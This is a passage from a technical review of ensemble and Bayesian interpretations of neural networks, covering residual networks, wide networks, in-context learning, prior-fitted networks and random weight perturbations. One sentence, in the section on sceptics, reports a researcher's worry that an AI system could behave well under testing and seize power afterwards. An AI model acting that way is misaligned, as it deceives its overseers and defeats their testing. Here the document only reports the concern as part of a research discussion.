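Veit and colleagues say that residual networks are "not strict ensembles", and their results support this. Deleting ten blocks leaves 2⁴⁴ (about 18 trillion) of the 2⁵⁴ paths. An ensemble with that many independent members left should predict almost exactly as before, but the error rate rose to about 20%, compared with about 6% for intact networks of this kind. The network's output also can't be divided into one part for each path, because the second block receives the sum y₀ + f₁(y₀) and is nonlinear.

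A follow-up, *Multi-Residual Networks* (2016), put ten parallel functions in each block. Its 14-layer network reached an error of 6.42%, about the same as 110-layer networks with as many weights. The paper presents this as support for the ensemble view, but the result would also make sense if the task doesn't need much depth.

Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026) revived the idea for language models in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*. Suppose that each of ℓ layers estimates the same overall change to the network's internal state, with independent errors, and contributes 1/ℓ of that change. The error of the average then shrinks as 1/√ℓ. Near its minimum, the loss grows with the square of the error, so the part of the loss due to limited depth should shrink as 1/ℓ. When they fitted about 200 published results from language models, this part shrank as 1/ℓ^1.2, with an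 uncertainty of ± 0.3 in the exponent. If the layers were instead small steps of one smooth calculation, the exponent should approach 3, as it did in their toy networks.

This is fair evidence of averaging, although Liu and colleagues cannot rule out other mechanisms that would produce the same scaling. But the layers average changes to an internal state, not finished predictions. Liu and colleagues also think that the layers form groups with different functions. When a model completes "The Space Needle is in downtown", an early group retrieves information about the Space Needle and a later one extracts "Seattle" from it. Neither group can produce the answer alone, so the averaging probably happens among layers with the same function, not among complete models.

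### Networks trained to hold several models

*Training independent subnetworks for robust prediction* (Havasi, Jenatton and colleagues, 2020) describes a design that meets all the conditions, a network with three inputs and three outputs. During training, the network receives three unrelated photographs at once, and each output must classify a different one. The other two photographs don't help an output classify its own, so the network learns to keep the three tasks separate. After training, it receives the same photograph three times and averages the three answers.

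Almost every unit they examined responded to only one of the inputs, and the three sub-models disagreed as much as separately trained networks do. When they instead gave a network one input and three output layers, the three predictions were nearly identical. The next table shows their CIFAR-100 results, with time in milliseconds per image.

| Network | Accuracy | Calibration error | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
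| Ordinary | 79.8% | 0.086 | 0.63 |
| One input, three outputs | 79.5% | 0.048 | 0.64 |
| Three inputs, three outputs | 82.0% | 0.022 | 0.64 |
| Ensemble of four networks | 82.7% | 0.021 | 2.54 |

Only a few sub-models fit in one network. Havasi and colleagues expected room for three or four, because engineers can often remove 70–80% of a network's connections without harming it, and performance peaked with between two and four. ResNet-50 had too little capacity for even two independent sub-models on ImageNet, so the researchers had to let the two share features by showing them the same photograph 60% of the time.

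*Embedded Ensembles* (2022) found that sub-models sharing a wide network can either stay nearly independent or become slight variations on one model. In the independent case, a particular finite number of sub-models works best. A network can therefore contain several nearly independent models, but here the training required it to, which ordinary training does not.

### Ensembles of ensembles

Kirsch (2024) suggests in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* that wide networks become ensembles on their own. He offers this to explain a result in *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole*, where Fellaji and Pennerath (2024) expected epistemic uncertainty to grow with network size but found that it collapses in large networks. If a wide network averages many sub-models, an ensemble of wide networks is an ensemble of ensembles, and its members agree because each has already averaged out the differences among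 its own sub-models.

For explicit ensembles, one can prove that this happens. Train S ensembles of M networks each, and let ensemble i predict the average

p̄ᵢ = (1/M) Σⱼ pᵢⱼ.

All the networks are independent draws from the same training procedure. By the law of large numbers, every p̄ᵢ approaches the same value as M grows, so the disagreement between ensembles goes to zero. The disagreement between individual networks does not, because mutual information splits into two parts:

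disagreement among all networks = disagreement between ensembles + mean disagreement within ensembles.

Suppose training produces a network that gives "cat" a probability of either 0.9 or 0.1, with equal chance. With a large number of ensembles, the disagreement in nats is as follows.

| Networks per ensemble | Between ensembles | Within ensembles |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.368 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.184 | 0.184 |
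| 10 | 0.033 | 0.335 |
| 100 | 0.003 | 0.365 |

For large M, the disagreement between ensembles is proportional to 1/M, like the variance of an average. We know no more about the photograph in the last row than in the first. The members of each ensemble still disagree, but someone who sees only each ensemble's average can't detect it. The argument isn't specific to neural networks, and Kirsch got the same result with random forests, which average decision trees.

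Kirsch also trained 24 residual networks on CIFAR-10 and grouped them in seven ways, from 24 groups of one to two groups of twelve. He measured the disagreement between groups on photographs of house numbers, which the networks had never seen. The disagreement shrank as the groups grew, and its AUROC for detecting the unfamiliar photographs slowly fell. He calls the fall modest but big enough to separate the best detection methods from simple baselines.

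Part of the shrinkage comes from having fewer groups, since the measured variance among S groups is on average only (S − 1)/S of the true variance. Going from 24 groups of one to two groups of twelve should reduce the measured variance about 23-fold, and averaging accounts for a factor of 12 of that. A small regression test avoided this problem by always using ten ensembles, with between 1 and 64 networks in each, and the disagreement still fell as the ensembles grew.

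### Wider networks

It is harder to tell whether one wide network behaves like one of these ensembles. Kirsch took a small network with two hidden layers, widened both by factors of up to 128, and trained ten copies at each width on handwritten digits. The table shows the mean disagreement among the ten copies on new digits and on pictures of clothing, and the AUROC for using that disagreement to tell clothing from digits.

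| Width | Accuracy | Disagreement, digits | Disagreement, clothing | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ×1 | 98.0% | 0.040 | 0.228 | 0.824 |
| ×4 | 98.6% | 0.023 | 0.192 | 0.840 |
| ×8 | 98.5% | 0.018 | 0.162 | 0.842 |
| ×32 | 98.7% | 0.011 | 0.110 | 0.847 |
| ×64 | 98.6% | 0.010 | 0.114 | 0.848 |
| ×128 | 98.5% | 0.010 | 0.110 | 0.848 |

Disagreement on clothing images halves and then stops falling. If the number of independent sub-models grew in proportion to width, going from ×32 to ×128 should have cut disagreement to about a quarter. So either the extra units add few independent sub-models, or something other than averaging causes the fall. Detection still improved slightly, because disagreement fell even more on the familiar digits.

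### Getting the sub-models out

Kirsch next tried to find the sub-models inside a single network of width ×64. He left its weights unchanged and learned ten masks, each of which keeps some rows and columns of every weight matrix and switches off the rest. He optimized the masks to classify the training digits well and to differ from one another. The ten sub-models disagreed almost as much as ten separately trained networks of the full width, and detected clothing nearly as well as an ensemble of much narrower networks.

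The sub-models therefore each work on their own and differ from one another, but the search selected them for both properties. The network has 6,144 hidden units, so there are about 10¹⁸⁴⁹ ways to choose which to keep, and it isn't very surprising that ten of the resulting sub-models fit the digits but give different predictions for clothing. Kirsch had also trained the network with a dropout rate of 0.1, which trains it to work with some units missing.

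It is unclear whether the whole network averages these sub-models. The entropy of their averaged prediction detected clothing less well than the entropy of the original network's prediction. Kirsch suspects that the masks leave out some of the weights. A more direct test would compare the two predictions image by image. Kirsch extracted sub-models at only one width. Repeating the extraction at several widths would also help, because on his account disagreement inside a network should grow as disagreement between networks falls, as it does for explicit ensembles.

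For large pretrained vision models, Kirsch used a simpler method. A standard residual network ends by averaging its features over a grid of image positions, here 7 × 7, and applying a linear classifier. Because the classifier is linear, applying it at each position and then averaging the scores gives exactly the same result. He treated the positions, or blocks of them, as members of an ensemble. But the 49 members have the same weights and differ only in which part of the photograph they mostly draw on. They may disagree because there is a dog in one corner and a sofa in another, which has nothing to do with uncertainty about the weights.

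The results were mixed. On ImageNet-v2, a newer and harder set of test photographs, disagreement among the 49 members tracked accuracy better than the original network's entropy did for two residual networks, but worse for a third. Calibration was worse for the largest extracted ensembles, and temperature scaling helped the original networks most. With MaxViT, a vision transformer, disagreement was less useful than entropy until Kirsch gave more weight to members with higher scores. He concludes that the extractions are consistent with implicit ensembling but do not prove that it causes the collapse.

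### Infinitely wide networks

Kirsch also appeals to the theory of infinitely wide networks. He writes that they all converge to the same function whatever their random start, so disagreement between them vanishes, although he calls the link to implicit ensembling speculative. *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models* (Lee, Xiao and colleagues, 2019), one of the papers he cites for this theory, gives a different result.

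The theory uses a function Θ(x, x′), the neural tangent kernel, which measures how much a training step on input x′ changes the output at x. In the limit of infinite width, it is the same for every random start and stays fixed during training. With squared error and a single training example (x₁, y), a network that starts as the function f₀ ends as

f(x) = f₀(x) + k(x) × (y − f₀(x₁)), where k(x) = Θ(x, x₁)/Θ(x₁, x₁).

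At x₁, k is 1, so every network outputs y. At other inputs, part of the starting function remains. For example, if y = 1 and k = 0.5 at a new input, a network that starts at 0.4 on the training input and −0.6 on the new one ends at −0.6 + 0.5 × 0.6 = −0.3 on the new input. A network that starts at −0.2 and 0.8 ends at 0.8 + 0.5 × 1.2 = 1.4. Both output 1 on the training input, but their outputs on the new input differ by 1.7. If both had started at zero everywhere, both would output 0.5 on the new input.

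The general formula of Lee and colleagues has the same form, with one term that depends only on the data and the kernel and another that depends on the random initialization. The second term is zero on the training inputs but generally not elsewhere, unless the network's initial outputs are zero. They compared the formula's predictions with 100 trained networks, each with three hidden layers of 8,192 units, and the predicted spread of outputs matched the observed spread well.

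So Kirsch's statement is wrong for networks with ordinary random initialization. As these networks get wider, disagreement should fall to a level above zero. This fits his results on clothing images, where disagreement levelled off at 0.11, better than a complete collapse would. The match is only suggestive, because his networks used dropout and a different loss. Disagreement also falls only slowly with size in language models, according to *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026). Lee and colleagues show that the remaining spread matches an exact Bayesian posterior if only the last layer is trained, but generally not if all layers are.

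The idea that width is averaging has a precise version for models that do start at zero. Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2024), in *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*, studied networks whose hidden units are random and fixed, so that training changes only the output weights. Under mild assumptions, if each network has more hidden units than there are training examples, an infinite ensemble makes exactly the same predictions as one infinitely wide network. With finitely many units, one large network and an ensemble of small ones still make nearly the same predictions. In a test on house prices, ensembles of ordinary networks had about the same error as single networks with the same total number of weights.

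This supports Kirsch's idea better than the masks do, but it concerns narrow networks trained separately. The pieces of a wide network are trained to fit the data together, so each piece does not have to fit the data alone.

The result also means that disagreement among narrow networks measures how much the prediction would change with more units. Since the narrow networks average out to the infinitely wide one, their variance is the expected squared difference between a narrow network's prediction and the infinitely wide network's. Dern and colleagues found that this variance is also proportional to a Bayesian posterior variance if the hidden units' outputs are Gaussian, but not in general. If the same holds for ordinary networks, low disagreement among very wide ones means that more units would hardly change the prediction, though more data still might.

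## General models, specialised models and inference over tasks

The members of an ensemble, implicit or explicit, all do the same task, whereas a chatbot does many tasks with a single weight setting. One explanation is that a general model acts as a mixture of task models and infers from its input which of them applies. On this account, it averages over tasks instead of weight settings, using the prompt as evidence instead of the training data.

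### Inferring the task from a prompt

The language model GPT-3 gives "Polish" the highest probability as the next word after "Albert Einstein was German, Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, Marie Curie was". It adapts to the task from the two examples in its input, without any change to its weights, which is known as in-context learning. It was trained only to predict the next word of ordinary text, not to learn from lists of examples.

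Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, proposed that the ability comes from the structure of documents. Each training document has a hidden concept, such as "short biography", which determines what tends to follow what. To predict the later sentences well, a model must infer the concept from the earlier ones. The examples in a prompt provide the same kind of evidence:

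p(output | prompt) = ∫ p(output | concept, prompt) p(concept | prompt) d(concept).

This is the formula for the Bayesian model average, with concepts in place of weight settings. If documents come from a mixture of concepts, any model that predicts them perfectly must give these probabilities, however it works inside. The claim therefore doesn't require the network to contain a separate sub-network for each task.

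A prompt like the one above is unusual text, because biographies go from nationality to occupation, not from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi". Xie and colleagues proved that the inference still works if each example carries enough evidence to outweigh the misleading jump after it. Suppose an example favours the right concept over a rival by 3 nats on average, and a jump can remove at most 1 nat. Ten examples then favour the right concept by about 20 nats, or almost 500 million to 1. If a jump could remove 4 nats, the proof would guarantee nothing. Longer examples help because they carry more evidence per jump. The proof also assumes that the model fits its training distribution exactly and that the prompt's concept is one of the training concepts.

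To test the theory, they generated artificial documents from five concepts and trained small transformers, the architecture behind most language models. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples. Extra examples didn't help when the training data contained only one concept. The networks also failed on prompts from new concepts, so they could select among tasks from their training but could not learn new ones.

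Two of their results don't fit perfect Bayesian inference so well. A 16-layer network was more accurate in context than a 12-layer one (84.7% compared with 81.2%), although both predicted held-out documents equally well. Reordering the same four examples changed accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points.

### A specialised and a general predictor

Whether a network can go beyond its training tasks depends on the prior over tasks it has in effect learned. Suppose the training data contain only two tasks, y = x and y = −x, each with Gaussian noise of variance 1. The prompt gives one example, x = 1 and y = 0.8, and the network must predict y at x = 1.

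A specialised predictor assigns probability only to the two training tasks. The likelihood of the example is proportional to e^(−(0.8 − 1)²/2) = 0.980 for y = x and to e^(−(0.8 + 1)²/2) = 0.198 for y = −x. The posterior probabilities are 0.83 and 0.17, so the prediction is 0.83 × 1 + 0.17 × (−1) = 0.66.

A general predictor allows any slope, with a standard normal prior. Its estimate of the slope is

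Σxy / (Σx² + 1) = 0.8/2 = 0.40,

and so is its prediction at x = 1. This method is ridge regression, which is least squares with weight decay.

Both predictors are exactly Bayesian, and each is the best possible if its own prior is right. The table gives the mean squared error of the estimated slope when every example has x = 1.

| Slopes met in use | Examples in the prompt | Specialised | General |
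|---|---|---|---|
| +1 or −1 | 1 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| +1 or −1 | 10 | 0.002 | 0.09 |
| Standard normal | 1 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Standard normal | 10 | 0.41 | 0.09 |

With one example, the specialised and general predictors have similar errors. With ten, the specialised predictor is almost perfect on its own tasks, but on other slopes its error is over four times that of the general one. More examples don't fix this. If the true slope is 0.3, the specialised predictor puts more and more probability on a slope of 1, the closer of its two options, and its squared error settles at 0.49. By then one hypothesis has all the probability, so the predictor shows no epistemic uncertainty. This is Minka's point about Bayesian averaging, applied to tasks.

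### How many tasks it takes

In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) tested which predictor a transformer learns. Each task was a set of eight slopes, one per input, drawn from a standard normal distribution. They chose a fixed number of tasks, generated 128 million prompts from them, each with new inputs and noise, and trained the network to predict the outputs. Because training used only those tasks, the specialised predictor had the lowest possible training loss.

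With up to about 64 tasks, the transformer matched the specialised predictor and did badly on new tasks. As the number of tasks grew, it behaved more like ridge regression, and with 32,768 tasks it did about as well as ridge regression on new ones. Training on more prompts per task made the network more specialised when the number of tasks was below a threshold somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768, and more general when it was above. It became more general even though it had already been trained on each task thousands of times and could have lowered its training loss by specialising.

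Raventós and colleagues tested whether the network was just storing its many training tasks imprecisely. They built a specialised predictor that replaced each training task with a small cloud of similar ones, and chose the spread that worked best on new tasks. The transformer still did better than this predictor. The threshold also rose only modestly with the size of the problem, from roughly 16,000 tasks with 8 inputs to 65,000 with 32, whereas the number of tasks needed to cover the space evenly grows exponentially. Stronger weight decay lowered the threshold but also made the predictions worse.

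The title's "non-Bayesian" is relative to the tasks in the training data, but ridge regression is exactly Bayesian relative to a prior over all possible slopes. The experiment shows that a network can end up with a much broader prior than the one in its training data, presumably because something in the architecture or the optimiser favours a broader prior. That is encouraging for general models, but nobody knows how to count the tasks in a collection of web pages, so we can't use the threshold to tell which side of it a language model is on.

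### General first, specialised later

Networks below the threshold often pass through a general phase before they specialise. In the smaller transformers of Raventós and colleagues, predictions first moved closer to those of ridge regression, then towards those of the specialised predictor. With four times as many tasks, this shift happened about twice as late in training.

Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, explain the turn as a changing trade-off between loss and complexity. They measured complexity with the learning coefficient λ from singular learning theory. The general solution is simpler but fits the training tasks slightly worse, so the specialised one overtakes it once there is enough data, as solution B overtook solution A in the earlier example. Training time can stand in for the amount of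 data here because every step uses newly generated prompts.

*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) finds the same two kinds of predictor in several settings and describes a network's behaviour as a weighted average of them. The weights are posterior probabilities that depend on each predictor's loss and complexity. In the example with two slopes, a weight of 1/4 on the specialised predictor and 3/4 on the general one would give 0.25 × 0.66 + 0.75 × 0.40 = 0.47. Each predictor already averages over tasks, so the account is Bayesian at two levels. However, it describes only behaviour, and a network that outputs 0.47 need not compute 0.66 and 0.40 first.

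These accounts seem to disagree with Raventós and colleagues about what unlimited training would do above the threshold. If only loss and complexity matter, any network large enough to represent the specialised solution should eventually adopt it, because its advantage in loss grows with the data. Raventós and colleagues expect the network to stay general. They trained some of their small transformers for four times as long and saw no switch to the specialised solution. But memorising 32,768 tasks means storing 262,144 slopes for a small reduction in loss, so the switch could come much later than any training run so far has reached.

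### The martingale test

Evidence from small transformers on regression problems may not carry over to large language models, which Falck and colleagues tested directly in 2024. As *AutoElicit* (2024) summarises their work, a Bayesian system must have the martingale property whenever the order of the data doesn't matter. They found that language models violate this property, and conclude that the models' in-context learning is not Bayesian.

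The property means that a forecaster can't expect its own forecast to drift. Suppose a coin of unknown bias has come up heads twice in three flips. With a uniform prior on the bias, the probability of heads on the next flip is (2 + 1)/(3 + 2) = 0.6. It will become 4/6 if that flip is heads and 3/6 if it is tails, so its expected value is still 0.6 × 4/6 + 0.4 × 3/6 = 0.6. If a forecaster instead moved from 0.6 to 0.8 after heads and 0.5 after tails, the average would be 0.68. If that forecaster learned from flips simulated from its own forecasts, its probability of heads would tend to keep rising without any new data.

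This is a serious objection to treating a language model's predictions as a coherent posterior over the bias of the coin. It is weaker against Xie and colleagues, because the order of ordinary text does matter. A perfect Bayesian model of documents could expect the fifth item in a list to differ from the fourth, and it would then fail the test. A model that has correctly inferred that the examples are coin flips should treat them as interchangeable, and a failure shows that it doesn't. It could still be doing approximate inference about what kind of document the prompt comes from. *AutoElicit* therefore checks whether a model's in-context predictions are Bayesian separately for each task.

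### Networks trained to give Bayesian predictions

Instead of hoping that ordinary training produces Bayesian behaviour, one can train for it. Prior-fitted networks, which Müller and colleagues introduced in 2021, learn from artificial datasets in the following way:

1. Draw a random task from a chosen prior, and generate a dataset from it.
2. Hide the output of one example, and give the network the rest of the dataset D along with the input x of the hidden example.
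3. Adjust the weights to raise the probability q(y | x, D) that the network gives to the hidden output y.
4. Repeat with a new task each time, for millions of tasks.

The loss is −log q(y | x, D), and its average over all the datasets is

constant + average of KL(p(y | x, D) ‖ q(y | x, D)),

where p(y | x, D) is the exact Bayesian prediction under the chosen prior. A network that minimises the loss therefore outputs the Bayesian model average. Nobody has to calculate a posterior at any point. In the example with slopes, a network trained on a standard normal prior would learn to answer the prompt (1, 0.8) with a Gaussian of mean 0.40 and variance 1.5 at x = 1. The noise contributes 1 to that variance and the remaining uncertainty about the slope contributes 0.5. Trained on only the two slopes +1 and −1, it would learn the specialised answer, with a mean of 0.66.

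TabPFN is the best-known network of this kind. It makes predictions for tables, such as patient records with one row per patient. The version published in *Nature* in 2025 learned from about a hundred million artificial tables and handles real ones with up to 10,000 rows. The user supplies the labelled rows as a prompt and gets predictions within seconds, with no further training. On tables up to that size, it was more accurate than earlier methods that had been tuned for hours.

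TabPFN is a general model with one set of weights that averages over a vast number of specialised models. The quality of that average depends on the prior, so a network trained only on straight lines would not fit a curve. TabPFN's output includes epistemic uncertainty about the task, but not about whether training found the right weights for the network. The proof that it is Bayesian applies to a perfectly trained network, and a real one can be far off on datasets unlike those it was trained on.

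### Specialised models near a general one

In-context learning specialises a model's behaviour by changing its input. Gan and Isola (2026) argue in *Neural Thickets* that changing the weights at random can also do this, because a large pretrained model has many specialised models close to it in weight space.

They measure how common these are by the solution density,

δ(m) = P(s(w + ε) ≥ s(w) + m),

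where w is the pretrained weight setting, s is the score on some task and ε is Gaussian noise, here with a standard deviation of 0.005 for every weight. The density is therefore the chance that a random change improves the score by at least m. It grew steadily with size in the Qwen2.5 family of language models. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, no random change left the smallest model (0.5 billion weights) as accurate as before, but 64% of changes to the largest (32 billion) did at least that well. On Countdown, where the model must combine given numbers to reach a target, the share rose from 8% to 60%.

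A change that helps might help with everything, or only with one task. To find out, Gan and Isola scored 500 randomly changed models on seven tasks. Four were mathematical (Countdown, GSM8K and two sets of harder problems), and the others were writing short programs, putting the sentences of a story in order, and classifying chemical reactions. They ranked the 500 models on each task and calculated

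spectral discordance = 1 − average correlation between the rankings of two tasks.

Discordance is 0 if the same models are best at everything and 1 if the rankings are unrelated. It rose with model size, and Gan and Isola conclude that the randomly changed models are specialists. The measure can't establish this alone, because the rankings would also be unrelated if the random changes made no real difference and the scores varied by luck.

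A one-dimensional example illustrates how such a neighbourhood could arise. Gan and Isola trained a small network to continue curves of several kinds, including straight lines, sine waves and square waves, then made 1,000 random changes to its weights and asked each version to continue a straight line. The original network continued it poorly, but the changed versions produced many different continuations, some close to the line. A network trained only on straight lines was almost perfect before any changes, and the changes produced little variety. Small changes to an untrained network had almost no effect. Variety in the training data therefore seems to matter, as it did for Raventós and colleagues.

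### Guessing and voting

Gan and Isola turned this into RandOpt, a training method that uses no gradients. It makes 5,000 randomly altered copies of the model, scores each on 200 examples of the task, keeps the best 50, and answers new questions by majority vote among them. With equal training compute, it performed about as well as standard methods, including reinforcement learning. On GSM8K, it raised the accuracy of a model with 3 billion weights from 79.8% to 87.1%, compared with 83.2% for one reinforcement learning method. RandOpt had an advantage in that comparison because it answers each question 50 times, while the reinforcement learning method answers once. Evolution strategies, another gradient-free method, reached 87.9% when it also used voting.

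A higher score on GSM8K doesn't necessarily mean better mathematics, because the marking program rejects correct numbers in the wrong format. Gan and Isola found that, for the 3-billion-weight model, format fixes contributed 19.0 percentage points, about three-fifths of the gain, and new correct reasoning contributed 12.3, while 0.7% of the problems went from right to wrong. They accept that much of the gain came from format, and suggest that a neighbourhood can contain specialists in format, style or knowledge as well as in reasoning.

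Gan and Isola conclude from these results that pretrained weights specify a distribution over models, and that the single model at its centre is a poor guide to what the distribution contains. Unlike with a Bayesian posterior, the researchers choose the distribution's width, and they use no likelihood until they select the best versions. The Laplace approximation and SWAG also use Gaussian noise around one solution, but they usually give networks that make similar predictions. Gan and Isola claim that around a large enough language model, the predictions differ in useful ways.

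They also had the best 50 variants of a 1.5-billion-weight model answer 500 training questions, then trained the original model on only the hard examples. The resulting model scored 74.9% on GSM8K, close to the 76.4% that the 50 variants reached by voting and well above the original model's 58.8%. A single set of weights can therefore capture most of the gain from voting.

### The same gains without changing the weights

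Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, reproduced the gains and then asked how much of the network must change to get them. On Countdown, RandOpt raised the score of OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, an open language model with 7 billion weights, from 66.6% to 90.8%. Changing a single component in the model's first block of layers recovered at least 85% of that gain.

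Dufour and colleagues then left all the weights unchanged. A language model picks each word by scoring every entry in its vocabulary. They drew one random number for each entry and added it to that entry's score, using the same numbers at every step and for every question. Each set of random numbers makes a slightly different predictor with a lasting preference for some words over others. They selected the best 50 of 5,000 predictors and took a vote among them, as in RandOpt. For comparison, they also took a vote among 50 answers sampled from the original model, with no selection. The table gives the accuracy of OLMo-3-7B-Instruct in per cent.

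| Task | One answer | Random weights | Random word scores | Plain vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 66.6 | 91.8 | 91.6 | 92.0 |
| GSM8K | 87.5 | 89.6 | 90.0 | 89.0 |
| MATH-500 | 51.0 | 70.0 | 72.7 | 67.3 |
| OlympiadBench | 27.0 | 38.0 | 39.9 | 38.2 |
| Programming | 62.8 | 73.2 | 72.6 | 73.6 |
| Story order | 64.0 | 64.7 | 64.7 | 64.2 |
| Chemistry | 28.6 | 42.6 | 39.8 | 36.3 |

Over four models and seven tasks, changing the weights and changing the word scores gave statistically indistinguishable results in 22 of 28 cases, and each did better in three of the other six. For the 7-billion-weight model, a plain vote explains most of the gain on most tasks. Selection matters more with weaker models. On Countdown with a 1.5-billion-weight model, for example, the plain vote reached 24.9%, compared with 33.2% for random changes to the weights and 40.4% for random changes to the word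 scores.

The chemistry results show that a specialist may be no more accurate than a fixed answer. On all three Qwen models tested, both methods scored 31.9%, exactly the score of a program that always names the most common type of reaction.

Dufour and colleagues also looked for the specialists directly. On Countdown, the best changed version of the 7-billion-weight model gained 11 points on the examples used to select it but only 2.4 on new ones. On 200 new questions, selected versions averaged 69.7% and randomly chosen ones 69.4%. This suggests that much of the ranking is luck, which could also produce a high discordance score.

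The finding that the selected changes don't cluster in any direction is less informative. Suppose the score depended on just one direction in a space of 7 billion dimensions. The selected changes would all lean slightly that way, but the expected cosine of the angle between two of them would be only about one billionth, far too small for the test to detect.

They also argue mathematically that small changes to the weights act mainly by shifting the word scores. At the noise level they used, a linear approximation correctly predicted 90% of the cases in which the changed network preferred a different next word. But any change to a network's weights must act through its outputs, so this can't rule out specialists. The stronger evidence against specialists is that random shifts in the word scores do just as well, even when the shifts don't depend on the question.

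A further test used image classification, where the network gives a single answer, so a small change cannot grow over a long chain of words. Random changes to a 6.7-billion-weight vision network improved accuracy on the hardest groups of images by at most one point, even after retraining its final layer. Random changes to the class scores gained 5 to 6 points on the two datasets with distribution shift. Most of that gain came from correcting how often the network predicts each class.

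### Whether weights still specify a distribution over models

Dufour and colleagues say that their results don't rule out useful structure around pretrained weights. But the results remove the main practical reason for believing in it, because nearby specialists are no longer needed to explain the gains from voting. Weights can still be said to specify a distribution over models, but this is much less informative than it seemed. Adding noise almost anywhere in a model gives a distribution over functions, and one weight setting with random word scores gives as useful a distribution as thousands of weight settings. The results also don't overturn the finding that solution density grows with model size, and they cover no model larger than 7 billion weights.

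The kind of noise matters somewhat. Yoshihara and Hamade (2026), in *Modular Norm RandOpt*, adjusted the size of the noise to each part of the network. On GSM8K, a vote among 25 such versions with no selection beat the best 25 of 300 from the original method. Good versions were only 1.2 to 1.8 times as common, so most of the gain came from how the correct answers were spread among the voters. Suppose 25 models answer two questions and give 26 correct answers in total. If all 25 are right on the first question and one is right on the second, the majority gets one question right. If 13 are right on each, it gets both. The average model is equally good in both cases, so the vote can improve without better specialists.

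The best evidence on whether real specialists exist comes from a search for a single model that does well without a vote. In *Can Bayesian Optimization Efficiently Find a Strong Single Expert in Neural Thickets?*, Cendra, Ezzerg and colleagues (2026) used the results from earlier candidates to choose the next one. On GSM8K, the search raised the score on the examples used for selection from 80% to 88%, but the score on new questions did not improve. On MATH-500, it found models that did slightly worse on new questions than the original model.

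On Countdown, however, one of ten runs produced a version of a 3-billion-weight model that solved 34.5% of new problems alone, while the original solved 15.5%. The ten runs averaged 19.7%. Later runs, including some restricted to the same small part of weight space, did not produce that version again. Strong specialists seem to exist near the pretrained weights, but they look rare at this size, and Gan and Isola's argument requires them to be common.

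## Whether the posterior over weights is worth computing

Researchers often rank approximations by how closely they match the exact posterior. That ranking matters only if the exact posterior predicts well, and sceptics doubt that it does for neural networks. Most of their doubts concern the prior.

### The sceptics' case

In *On Frequentism and Bayesian Dogma*, a dialogue on the forum LessWrong, the researcher Adrià defends frequentism against another researcher, Daniel. Frequentists study how a method performs over all the data sets that might have come up, without needing a prior over hypotheses. Adrià counts neural networks as a success for this attitude, because researchers tried many algorithms without quite understanding them and kept the ones that worked. Adrià also argues that Bayesian machine learning needs far more computation for the same or worse results.

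The comments under the dialogue explain why it is hard to choose a prior. If we use a neural network with random weights as a prior over functions, we have to choose its size. Making the network infinite would avoid an arbitrary choice, but an infinitely wide network loses its internal features, and the output of an infinitely deep one stops depending on the input. We have to choose a finite size and the distribution over the weights from experience of what works, so the resulting prior reflects engineering practice more than anyone's beliefs about photographs.

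Daniel agrees that Bayesian methods have done badly in machine learning, but he doesn't think trial and error is enough. An AI system could behave well while people test it and seize power afterwards, so he thinks we need either a theory that steers us away from such systems or a way to inspect their insides. He doubts that Bayesianism is that theory. The two finally agree that Bayesianism strictly applies only when computation is unlimited.

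Having to approximate the posterior weakens a traditional argument for Bayesian methods, that anyone whose beliefs break the rules of probability is irrational and will accept bets that are sure to lose. Farquhar (2022), in *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks*, points out that the argument only divides reasoners into rational and irrational. Every approximation counts as irrational, so the argument gives no reason to prefer dropout to a Laplace approximation, or the reverse. Farquhar would judge approximations by how useful their predictions are in particular decisions, which he admits is a largely frequentist standard.

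The model may also be unable to represent the true function, as in Minka's example of the three circles. This is less likely with large networks, but many of the functions they can represent fit the training data perfectly, and the relative probabilities of those functions depend only on the prior.

### Priors that prevent learning

In their 2020 blog post *A Sober Look at Bayesian Neural Networks*, Gelada and Buckman mainly object that the prior may be generalization-agnostic, meaning that it gives similar probability to functions that do well on new inputs and functions that do badly. With such a prior, we can't learn anything about some inputs from data about others.

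Suppose there are 1,000 possible photographs and two labels, and the prior gives all 2¹⁰⁰⁰ ways of labelling them the same probability. After we see the labels of 999 photographs, two labellings remain, which differ only on the last photograph. Each label for that photograph still has a probability of 1/2, as it did before we saw any data.

Gelada and Buckman suspect that real networks have priors of this kind. A network can fit the training set together with extra photographs that have wrong labels, so some weight settings fit the training set perfectly but do terribly on other data. Training moves the weights only slightly from their starting values, whether the labels are right or wrong, so the good and bad settings are close together and a Gaussian prior gives them similar probability. They suggest that Bayesian networks may work in practice only because the approximations are far from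 the true posterior. They describe this part of their argument as pure speculation.

Gelada and Buckman are right that a useful prior must favour functions that generalise, but their argument doesn't show that the usual prior fails to do so. The weak step is their comparison of two points in weight space, which ignores that simple functions seem to occupy far more of that space than complex ones, as Mingard and colleagues argue. *Why neural networks generalise* argues that we can trust this pattern because it appears under several measures of complexity.

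Mathematicians have also tried to prove that the posterior settles on the true function as data accumulate. *Posterior concentrations of fully-connected Bayesian neural networks with general priors* (2024) extends such results to the Gaussian priors that people use in practice, for smooth true functions. These theorems usually assume the network grows more slowly than the dataset.

If the network and the data grow together, the posterior may never narrow. In *Can Bayesian Neural Networks Make Confident Predictions?*, Fisher and Marzouk (2025) studied networks with one hidden layer and allowed only a finite list of settings for the inner weights, so they could calculate the posterior average exactly. They built 1,000 settings that all fit the training data equally well. As they increased the numbers of inputs, hidden units and training examples in fixed proportion, the spread of predictions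 grew. However, their prior gave probability only to settings they had constructed to fit. When they drew 200,000 settings from a Gaussian instead, fewer settings often contributed noticeably to the average in larger networks with more data, which is some evidence of narrowing.

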